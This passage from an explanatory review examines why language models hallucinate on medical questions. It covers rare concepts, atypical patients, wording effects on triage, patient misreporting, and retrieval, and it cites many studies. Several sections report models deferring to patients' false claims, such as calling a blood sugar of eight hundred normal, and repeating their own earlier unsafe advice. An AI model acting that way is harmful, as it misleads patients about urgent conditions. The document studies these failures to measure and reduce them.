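GPT-5.2 often made a different mistake, giving codes from other vocabularies such as LOINC, which many laboratories use. For MCV, it sometimes gave the correct LOINC code even though the prompt asked for SNOMED CT. A more familiar association seems to have displaced the one the task required.

The correlation may also hide an effect, because it measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a few concepts are extremely common while most are rare. The table shows invented results for 1,000 concepts, each tested once.

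| Occurrences in hospital notes | Concepts | Invented codes | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The hallucination rate is three times as high for the rarest concepts as for the most common, yet the correlation between frequency and invented codes is about −0.04. Using the logarithm of frequency would only change it to −0.08, because a single yes-or-no result for each concept is a very noisy measure. Half of the concepts in the study's dataset occurred no more than twice, so its data were probably noisy too. Rare concepts did not necessarily have a much higher rate in the study, but comparing rates across frequency bands would test this better than a correlation does.

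The study also found that models invented codes somewhat more often for more specific concepts, perhaps because specific codes are rarer in training text, but the correlation was only 0.09.

The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system. They used its software to revise the reference answers and to count concepts in the 100,000 summaries. They acknowledge that this favours their system in the accuracy comparison. This bias matters less for the rate of invented codes, since anyone with the US edition can check whether a code exists.

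### Errors that more medical text might not prevent

OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, correctly diagnosed 3.6 per cent of Jiang and colleagues' ultra-rare cases, compared with 4.6 per cent for the Llama model. If unfamiliar terms were the main cause of medical errors, the extra training on medical text should have helped. But one comparison can't settle the matter, because medical training can also damage other abilities or leave out the relevant diseases.

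Errors in reasoning are another reason to doubt that rarity is the main cause. In tests of 11 models on seven kinds of medical task, physicians attributed 64 to 72 per cent of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. A model can define every term in a patient's record correctly and still list a drug as the cause of a rash that began before the patient took the drug.

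Rarity most convincingly explains errors about specific details that few documents state, such as an obscure drug's mechanism or a concept's code number. It probably also contributes to poor diagnosis of ultra-rare diseases, though its effect is hard to separate from the difficulty of the cases. It does not explain a false conclusion about a common disease when the model can state the relevant facts but fails to apply them.

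## What happens when a patient does not fit the usual pattern?

Language models can give bad advice about an unusual patient even when they can describe the disease accurately. Some of these errors seem to come from following the usual pattern too closely, while others depend largely on how researchers pose the question and score the answer. When one team varied the wording and answer format of four emergency cases, the share of answers it counted as not urgent enough ranged from 17 to 50 per cent.

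### When the commonest diagnosis is the right guess

Suppose 1,000 patients have a fever and a headache. Of these, 980 have a viral infection and 20 have scrub typhus, a mite-borne bacterial infection that can leave a dark scab at the bite. The table uses invented numbers.

| What the doctor knows | Viral infection | Scrub typhus | Probability of scrub typhus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and headache | 980 | 20 | 2% |
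| Also a rash | 98 | 8 | 8% |
| Also a dark scab | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| No dark scab | 979 | 10 | 1% |

By Bayes' rule, each finding multiplies the odds of scrub typhus by

share of typhus patients with the finding / share of viral patients with the finding

The odds of scrub typhus against a virus start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A rash is four times as common in scrub typhus, so by itself it raises the odds to 4 to 49, and a virus is still much more likely. The scab is 490 times as common, so by itself it raises the odds to 10 to 1. "Virus" is therefore the best guess until the scab is mentioned. A model that still answers "virus" after that is following a surface correlation even though the evidence now favors scrub typhus.

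Ten of the patients with scrub typhus have no scab. Anyone who names the most likely disease on this evidence will misdiagnose all ten, however much they know, so a wrong diagnosis of an atypical patient doesn't by itself show bad reasoning. But the most likely diagnosis doesn't always determine what a doctor should do. If missing a case does 199 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test, a doctor should test anyone whose probability of scrub typhus is above 1 in 200, including patients without a scab.

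*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) reports a real test with a feverish patient in which eight of ten models missed scrub typhus. The models may have lacked information about the disease or been too strongly biased toward more common ones. Asking them to describe scrub typhus would help show which explanation is right.

### Unusual cases from hospitals and journals

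Open models missed about 60 per cent of the rare diseases in the hospital notes of 145 patients, according to *MIMIC-RD*. The patients whom the models diagnosed correctly tended to have symptoms closer to the documented descriptions of their diseases. This is consistent with the models relying on textbook patterns, but a doctor would also have less evidence for diagnosing a patient with few of the textbook signs.

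Medical images allow a cleaner test because the unusual feature is visible. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 images of atypical anatomy of comparable quality. GPT-5's accuracy was 36 percentage points lower on the atypical images, and more reasoning did not help models on those images. Models chose "unsure" for at most 10 per cent of them. Counting fingers requires no rare medical knowledge, so the errors are more likely to come from a surface correlation (hands nearly always have five fingers) than from missing knowledge. The models may also be bad at seeing unfamiliar shapes.

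Other results are more favourable. *CUPCase* (Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,562 published case reports of rare diseases, unusual presentations of common diseases and unexpected responses to treatment. GPT-4o chose the right diagnosis from a list 87.9 per cent of the time. With only the first fifth of each report, it was still right about 76 per cent of the time. Either the opening is usually enough to identify the diagnosis or the list of options makes the question much easier, so the high score is weak evidence that the model can use an unusual detail.

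*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* compared seven models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 difficult cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions covered 76.1 per cent of what the researchers called instructive diagnoses, compared with 45.5 per cent for the gastroenterologists when they could use search engines and other resources. So a model may do worse on unusual patients than on ordinary ones and still do better than a specialist.

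### Replacing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options of exam questions instead of the patients. They took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. The researchers then gave six models both versions of these questions and asked them to reason step by step. The table shows three of the models.

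| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models' scores fell by 26 to 37 points. Missing knowledge can't easily explain this, because the models had answered most of the same questions correctly in their original form. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns and would be unreliable with patients who don't fit them.

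The first conclusion is plausible, since models may have memorised some MedQA questions, as Gallifant and colleagues suspected. But the new task is also harder, because a model must judge that even the most plausible remaining option is wrong, whereas it could answer the original question by picking the most plausible option. "None of the other answers" may also be rare as a correct answer in the exams in models' training data. Replacing a wrong option with the phrase would show how much the phrase itself reduces their accuracy.

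The second conclusion is weaker because the patient in each question stayed the same. The experiment mainly shows that the models are sensitive to test format, and perhaps that they rely somewhat on surface correlations between questions and answers. Performance dropped the least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason.

### Typing errors, tone and extra spaces

Patients can also be unusual in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, and changed each in nine ways that should not affect the advice. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, to answer the patient. They recorded whether each answer recommended managing at home, visiting a clinician, or having a test or referral.

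Models sometimes give different advice when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining effect of five of the changes on advice about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed (percentage points) | Wrongly changed to managing at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
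| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 per cent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but that figure counts changes in both directions. The models' overall accuracy stayed about the same, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the patients whom the models wrongly told to stay at home.

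A language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote the messages in a different tone and extracted the advice from the answers. It may have altered a symptom while making a message more dramatic or less certain. The results for spaces and capitals are better evidence because a simple program made those changes and could not have altered the medical content.

The models gave different advice about the same symptoms, so missing knowledge does not seem to be the cause. They could have learned to associate a dramatic tone with milder complaints if the two tend to occur together in the training text. It is hard to think of a similar link for extra spaces, so their effect suggests a more general lack of robustness.

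Doctors might also respond to a patient's tone, so a later study by the same group, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared them with models. It collected 7,356 judgements from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original version. GPT-4o was right on 91.7 per cent of the original cases and the physicians on 90.5 per cent, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the patient used colourful language.

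Because a rewrite might have changed a case enough to justify different advice, the researchers looked only at cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same.

| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 |

This selection partly explains the physicians' stability, so the comparison is unfair to the models. The drops for Qwen and DeepSeek are still large. MedGemma was among the most stable but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so stability alone isn't a good reason to choose a model.

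In the 2025 study, the changes led models to recommend less care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. The studies used different models and different ways of asking for advice. Together they show that wording can change a model's advice, but they don't establish that models generally recommend too little care to people who write informally.

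### Judging how urgent a case is

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They presented each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the problem. The chatbot had to choose one of four urgency levels. The table covers the half of the cases with a single correct level.

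| Correct advice | Answers | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The researchers suggest that the chatbot tends to give middling answers, perhaps because very mild and very serious cases are scarce in its training text. But the 64 emergency answers cover only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot recognised the emergency in all 128 answers. Combining both sets gives an error rate of 33 in 192, or 17 per cent, so the headline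 figure depends heavily on the choice of cases.

The contrast suggests that the chatbot handles textbook emergencies well but has trouble when a patient looks stable but is getting worse. In its explanations for the asthma case, the chatbot identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Models do not always explain their choices accurately, but it seems more likely that a surface correlation overrode a decisive finding than that the chatbot lacked the relevant knowledge.

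A crisis banner linking to a suicide helpline was also unreliable. When a 27-year-old mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, though normal blood tests should make no difference. For another patient, according to the study's supplement, it appeared in only seven of 16 versions without results but in all 16 with them. The banner belongs to the platform, so these failures may be weak evidence about the underlying model.

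In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave only the basic version of each of the same 60 cases to six other models. They varied the wording of the case and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could write freely. The table shows how often they judged the answers to the four emergency cases not urgent enough.

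| | Answer by letter | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Wording like a patient's | 21% | 50% |

Every error behind the 50 per cent figure was an answer scored as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", the next level down. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day. For possible ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check. The four-level scale has no level for such advice. A physician on the team rated both sampled answers of this kind as safe.

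Forcing a model to choose a letter can also make it look worse. On another asthma case that the team wrote, three models recommended emergency care in 0, 16 and 24 per cent of attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in every attempt when they could write freely. The models generated new answers for each format, so the researchers could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how they scored it.

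The asthma attack described without measurements remained difficult in every format. Even with the original wording and a letter, the six models called it an emergency in only four of 12 attempts. The three physicians who set the correct levels for Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed closely, but the physician who checked the replication doubted that this case was an emergency, so some of the apparent error is a disagreement between doctors. The six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department every time they answered the original prompt, so ChatGPT Health's trouble with that patient was not just a product of the format.

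More recent systems still make such errors, at different rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 conveyed too little urgency in 8 per cent of 50 high-risk answers about breathing problems, compared with 16 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 per cent for Grok 4.1. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that a tool designed for physicians tended towards caution.

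### When a true reply is the wrong one

A patient can also be unusual in how they understand a reply. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that this creates a risk for psychiatric patients that better factual accuracy would not remove. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A model's most probable replies suit a typical member of the population whose writing it learned from.
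2. Psychiatric patients are more likely than other people to interpret messages in unusual ways, for example because of paranoia or intoxication.
3. Whether a reply is suitable depends on the patient's condition and circumstances as well as on whether it is true.
4. Better prompts and further training can teach a model what is typical of a group of patients, but not everything that matters about one patient at one moment.

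The first three imply that a reply suited to most people may harm some patients. All four together imply that developers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

A man with paranoid schizophrenia writes that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or hide would suit someone in real danger, but here it could strengthen a delusion. Recognising the delusion is not enough, because the right response also depends on the patient's state of mind. Another patient might report that aliens are sending messages to his brain. Telling him that this is false may help if he trusts the clinician and wants to test his beliefs, but it may agitate him if he is in acute distress.

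The example for the fourth premise is a patient who is afraid of running out of medication and panics when snow closes the only nearby shop. Her partner, who usually calms her, is stranded at work. A model given her diagnosis but not her situation might suggest calling her partner or waiting out the storm, which could make her feel more isolated.

The best reply disputes the first premise, because a model's answer depends on the whole conversation. Signs of paranoia can therefore make a clinician's kind of answer more probable than the usual one. Later training can strengthen this tendency, and the model can ask the patient questions. Human therapists also rely on patterns and work with incomplete information. Even if nobody can eliminate the risk of a bad answer, it may be smaller than the risk of getting no help.

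Garcia and colleagues answer that a person in crisis may be unable to explain what matters, and that text leaves out facial expressions and body language. They also concede that the woman in the snowstorm could not have seen a therapist either. Their argument therefore doesn't show that chatbots are worse than the alternatives, and its main examples are hypothetical. But the third premise still holds, so a test that scores only whether statements are true will miss some harmful answers. Such a failure would come from reading the message in the typical way or from missing information about the patient, rather than from missing medical knowledge.

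The reply also assumes that a model can tell when it needs to ask a question or involve a person. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The chatbots underrated the urgency of psychiatric emergencies in 23 cases, and reported high confidence in all of them. They reported high confidence in 95.6 per cent of all their ratings, so there would be about a 36 per cent chance of this even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. Their confidence was therefore nearly useless as a warning. The messages contained every fact needed to judge the urgency, so missing context can't explain these errors.

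## How do hallucinations arise in a medical conversation?

Many tests give a language model a complete and accurate description of a patient. In a real consultation, the patient may leave out a symptom, misremember a diagnosis or state something false as fact, and the model may then base its answer on incomplete or false information. Rare terms and obscure sources make some of the model's errors more likely, but models also make errors on common topics such as fevers, chest pain and blood sugar.

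### A consultation, step by step

Suppose a man is having a heart attack. He feels pressure in his upper abdomen and tells a chatbot that he has stomach pain. He is also sweating, but he blames the warm room and doesn't mention it. When the chatbot asks about heart problems, he says he has none. Later, he mentions that he takes a tablet for angina, which is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The chatbot does not ask about the contradiction. It summarizes the case as stomach pain in a man with no heart disease and recommends an antacid.

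The patient's account contains a false premise (that the pain comes from his stomach), an omission (the sweating) and a contradiction. The chatbot's summary is a hallucination, because the angina tablet is evidence that the man does have heart disease. The model then predicts its next words from text that includes this summary. The model's advice about antacids may be accurate for the patient described in the summary, so someone who checked only the advice might find nothing false in it. The only rare thing in this example may be the way the man describes his pain.

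Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Listen to the Patient*, give a similar example and estimate how often patients misreport their condition. They found signs of misreporting in 16.9 per cent of conversations in a public collection of real online consultations. About half of these cases involved a symptom unrelated to the rest of the patient's account, 39 per cent involved contradictions, and 11 per cent involved denials of important symptoms.

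A program found these cases by tracking which medical terms usually occur together. It measured the link from one term to another as

weight = times both terms occur together / times the first term occurs

If stomach pain came up 1,000 times, 600 times with nausea and twice with jaw pain, nausea would get a weight of 0.6 and jaw pain 0.002. The program treats a symptom with no established link to the others as a sign of misreporting. But it would treat an accurate report from a patient with an atypical presentation, or with two unrelated illnesses, the same way. The 16.9 per cent may therefore include some accurate accounts of unusual illnesses, and a chatbot that treated every unlikely symptom as misreported would misjudge those patients.

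Models can also fill a gap in the patient's account with a guess. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked several models to describe a medical image that he had deliberately left out. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, the models made up a diagnosis based on the person's age, gender and race 18 per cent of the time. When the missing image was a chest X-ray, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for about 77 per cent of young Black patients. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans than white Americans, so GPT-5 seems to have used a surface correlation in place of the missing evidence. Detecting that the image was missing would have prevented this error and required no medical knowledge.

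### One invented detail

In August 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of how models respond to a single false detail. They wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to several models, first without guidance and then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate (Mount Sinai, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*).

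Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports results for 300 cases and six models. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed an invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid.

| Responses that accepted the invented detail | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
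| GPT-4o (the best model) | 53% | 23% |

Without the warning, the worst model, a smaller version of DeepSeek, accepted the detail in more than 80 per cent of cases. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, had no real effect, so the errors were probably not just a result of random sampling.

An invented term should be almost absent from the training text, so these look like failures on low-probability inputs, but part of the problem also seems to be deference, meaning that the model accepts something because the user has said it. The warning helped some models even though it did not identify the invented term or add any medical knowledge, so those models must already have had enough information to doubt at least some of the terms. Jung and Gonen's results fit this explanation, since their models accepted more invented terms when a question was worded as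 if the term were real.

The scores may overstate the benefit of the warning. A response passed if it avoided the invented detail, so a lower failure rate does not mean that models told users about the mistake. The warning may also have made models treat real details as suspect, which the scoring did not measure.

Besides patients' own statements, false details can come from typing errors, misheard symptoms and text copied forward from earlier notes, according to Medical Economics. Once such a detail is in a medical record, a model may repeat it to people who have no reason to question it.

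### Patients who contradict themselves

Most patients do not mention invented diseases. In *Beyond Idealized Patients*, Li, Jie and colleagues (2026) studied difficulties that arose without anyone planting them. They collected 692 dialogues in English and Chinese, some role-played and some from real online consultations. They cut off each dialogue just after the patient behaved in one of four ways and asked 11 models to write the doctor's next reply.

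| What the patient does | Dialogues | The reply fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes contradictory statements | 91 | Uses them without resolving the contradiction |
| States a medical falsehood | 65 | Accepts the falsehood without correcting it |
| Diagnoses themselves | 275 | Relies on the diagnosis without checking it |
| Resists care | 261 | Gives in without examining the refusal |

Failures were uncommon in these dialogues. The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge, and it flagged three of GPT-5's 692 replies (0.4 per cent) as failures and 95 of those from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (14 per cent). The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and confirmed 189 failures in total. They did not review every reply GPT-4o passed, so they may have missed some failures.

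When the researchers continued each of the 189 conversations with another language model playing the patient, the models playing the doctor rarely corrected their mistakes. A real patient might object more often than a simulated one, but only if they noticed the mistake.

Models of all kinds had trouble with contradictions. In one real exchange, a parent said they had given their baby a little millet porridge but also said they had not introduced any new foods. To test this more systematically, Li and colleagues edited a conversation to include two incompatible statements from a parent, for example that the baby had not had a fever and that the baby had a fever most nights. They used 50 such pairs, each in both orders. The table shows how many times four of the ten models failed to resolve the contradiction.

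| Failures out of 50 | Parent mentions the symptom last | Parent mentions the symptom first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 38 |

The order of the parent's statements affected how the models failed. When the parent mentioned the symptom last, the models treated it as present in 71 per cent of their failures. When the parent mentioned the symptom and then denied it, that share fell to 32 per cent. In another 35 per cent of these failures the models ignored the contradiction, and in 25 per cent they treated the baby as healthy. Wrongly assuming illness is usually safer than letting a parent's later reassurance rule out a symptom that the model should have asked about.

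Another test began with a patient who said that his diabetes was under control and that his blood sugar was "eight hundred", a dangerously high level. The researchers replaced this figure with 50 other abnormal measurements, such as a blood pressure of 168/102, and kept the patient's reassuring tone. Llama 3.3 70B failed to question 35 of the 50 measurements, compared with 31 for GPT-4, nine for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 28 of its 35 failures, Llama hallucinated by telling the patient that the value was normal or reassuring.

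Textbooks and health websites give the normal ranges for blood pressure and blood sugar, so a lack of training data is unlikely to explain the errors. More plausibly, the models deferred to the patient. This could be tested by asking each model separately whether the measurement was normal, without the patient's claim that all was well. A model that had deferred would then answer correctly.

Deferring to patients is sometimes appropriate, since they are usually right about their own symptoms. When the researchers instructed models to watch for the four behaviours, the models failed less often, but most also began correcting many more patients who had said nothing wrong.

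### Errors in the model's own earlier replies

Some of the errors in a conversation come from the model itself. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, planted errors in realistic medical conversations, sometimes in the replies attributed to the assistant. In one original conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant advises calling the emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant says the symptoms may be due to stress and suggests resting at home. The user then asks how best to rest. To pass, the model has to contradict the earlier advice and tell the user to get medical help.

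A model may stay consistent with the earlier conversation because, in most text, a speaker who has just called a pain harmless goes on treating it as harmless. A reply that reverses the advice is therefore an improbable continuation. This differs from the low probability of a rare disease, because the conversation itself makes the right answer unlikely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors and wrote criteria for a good answer, and 60 physicians checked the results. DeepSeek-R1 then graded the answers. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model's answers failed to meet. For the conversations, the rate was 16.5 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, 35.7 per cent for both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.4 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 51.3 per cent for a large Qwen3 model and 79.3 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The paper's headline figure of 29.1 per cent for Claude also includes questions about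 written case reports, on which Claude did worse.

These rates are not directly comparable with the share of replies that contain a falsehood. For example, one case report comes with a question about an invented tumour index, and the grading criteria require the answer to discuss kidney function. An answer that rejected the index but didn't discuss kidney function would fail one criterion without saying anything false. Two of the tested models were also used to write or grade the test, which may have affected their scores. Measuring how much the planted errors contributed would require the same models' results on the original conversations.

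Invented medical entities and invented sources misled most of the models especially often. As in the Mount Sinai study, it is hard to say how much of this was due to unfamiliar terms and how much to deference, because the altered conversation treated the inventions as real.

### Claims and references over three turns

In the main part of the HalluHard benchmark, Fan and colleagues tested models in conversations without planted errors. They used a language model to write exam-style questions from published medical guidelines, for example about how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer. Another model then asked natural follow-up questions, for a total of three turns. The models under test had to cite a source for every factual claim.

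The researchers used a language model to check these claims in the following steps:

1. Extract the claims and their references, and sample up to five claims from each answer.
2. Search the web for the cited source, refining the search if necessary.
3. Fetch the text of the source, including PDF files, and select the relevant passages.
4. Judge whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim.

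A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step, and the rate is

hallucinated claims / claims that could be extracted and verified

The table shows the results for medical guidelines.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 74.0% | 48.8% |

A true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attaches it to the wrong guideline, so the 85.6 per cent figure is not the share of Claude's medical statements that were false. This rule also makes the test much harder than answering a patient's question without references. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

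The automatic judge's decisions matched those of human reviewers 97.0 per cent of the time for references and 87.9 per cent for content. That comparison covered only ten answers, all to research questions rather than medical ones.

A single hallucination rate also hides differences in harm. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) make this point about dentistry, where an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would affect a clinician's decisions quite differently.

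How often information appears in the training data could explain much of the poor performance without web search. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an incorrect reference for 38.6 per cent of claims, and the source did not support the content of 83.9 per cent. Fan and colleagues suggest that many web pages repeat a paper's title, but few give its detailed findings. They did not count these mentions, but the pattern is what we would expect if models have more trouble with details that appear in few documents. Web search reduced the two figures to 7.0 and 29.5 per cent, so the model still quite often cited a real source that did not support what it said.

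The hallucination rate for medical questions also rose over the three turns. Each turn's rate is the share of claims in that turn that are hallucinated, so the rise is not simply due to longer conversations containing more claims. The researchers believe that models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they looked at conversations about research questions and counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later.

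| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

Models repeated some of their incorrect references but not most, so repetition may explain only part of the rise. Follow-up questions may also have asked for more specific details, which are rarer in training text. The programming conversations in the same benchmark show that what users ask for in later turns matters. The hallucination rate in those conversations fell over the three turns, apparently because users moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a particular function. To isolate the effect of earlier mistakes, researchers could replace a model's first answer with a correct one and ask the same follow-up question.

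### From the conversation to the decision

Patients also have to describe their symptoms well and recognise good advice when they get it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined being a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

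| Relevant condition identified | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when the models had to rely on what participants told them, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the groups with a model. At that ratio, if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action.

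The models clearly had the medical knowledge to name these conditions, so rarity can't explain the difference. Participants' omissions explain some of it. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single phrase that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". The responses also showed a serious lack of robustness. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

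Participants had difficulty telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant. They would have done nearly as well by picking at random from the model's suggestions. Some participants steered a conversation away from a model's mistake, but these results give little reason to rely on patients to catch errors.

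The participants were not ill, and real patients may describe their own symptoms more fully than someone working from a script. The models were also older, and newer ones might ask better questions. But the trial shows that testing a model on complete case descriptions can greatly overstate how much it helps users.

### Rarity, deference and accumulated context

Most of these studies combine several possible causes of hallucination. When a patient mentions a fictional drug, for example, the model may hallucinate because the name is unfamiliar or because the patient treats the drug as real. Researchers could separate these causes by varying them independently. The table illustrates this with invented hallucination rates for questions about whether a drug causes a symptom that it does not cause.

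| | Common drug | Rare drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patient asks whether the drug causes the symptom | 5% | 15% |
| Patient says that the drug causes the symptom | 25% | 40% |

In this example, rarity adds 10 to 15 percentage points and the patient's assertion adds 20 to 25. Asking the same questions at the beginning and end of a long conversation would measure the effect of accumulated context.

The evidence that rarity causes hallucinations is strongest for unsupported citations, where models need details that few documents contain. Deference better explains why models accepted dangerous measurements that a patient called normal. The evidence that accumulated context causes hallucinations is weaker. Models often fail to correct an earlier mistake, but the rise in hallucinations over HalluHard's three turns could have other causes.

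An analysis of wrong diagnoses also suggests that missing knowledge matters less in stronger models. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters classified the causes of 928 incorrect responses. They attributed 19.3 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and 32.3 per cent of Gemini 1.0 Pro's to missing knowledge, compared with 4.2 per cent of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Most of the stronger models' errors came from ignoring or misinterpreting important clues. Raters can't see what a model has learned, so they may have mistaken some gaps in knowledge for misinterpretation. The cases were also written descriptions that already included the clues, whereas in a conversation the model may first have to ask for them.

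## What reduces these failures?

Language models make fewer errors about rare facts when they can look the facts up. Looking facts up helps much less when a model already has the right information and misuses it, and in one medical study doing so made answers slightly less accurate. Other methods get a model to decline uncertain questions or check its own work, but they lose some correct answers or take extra computing time.

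### Looking facts up

Retrieval gives a model relevant text to read before it answers. A basic system works in four steps:

1. Divide a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, into short passages.
2. Rank the passages by how well they match the user's question. BM25, an older program, looks for shared words, while neural retrievers such as Contriever compare numerical representations of meaning.
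3. Add the best passage or passages to the prompt.
4. Have the model answer the question.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues gave models the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph for each question. With Contriever as the retriever, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects. Contriever generally worked better than BM25, another retriever, but BM25 worked better for the least popular subjects, perhaps because rare names are easy to match exactly.

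Retrieval also caused some errors. The table shows what happened when GPT-3 answered with and without Contriever.

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Passage contained the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 24% | 83% |
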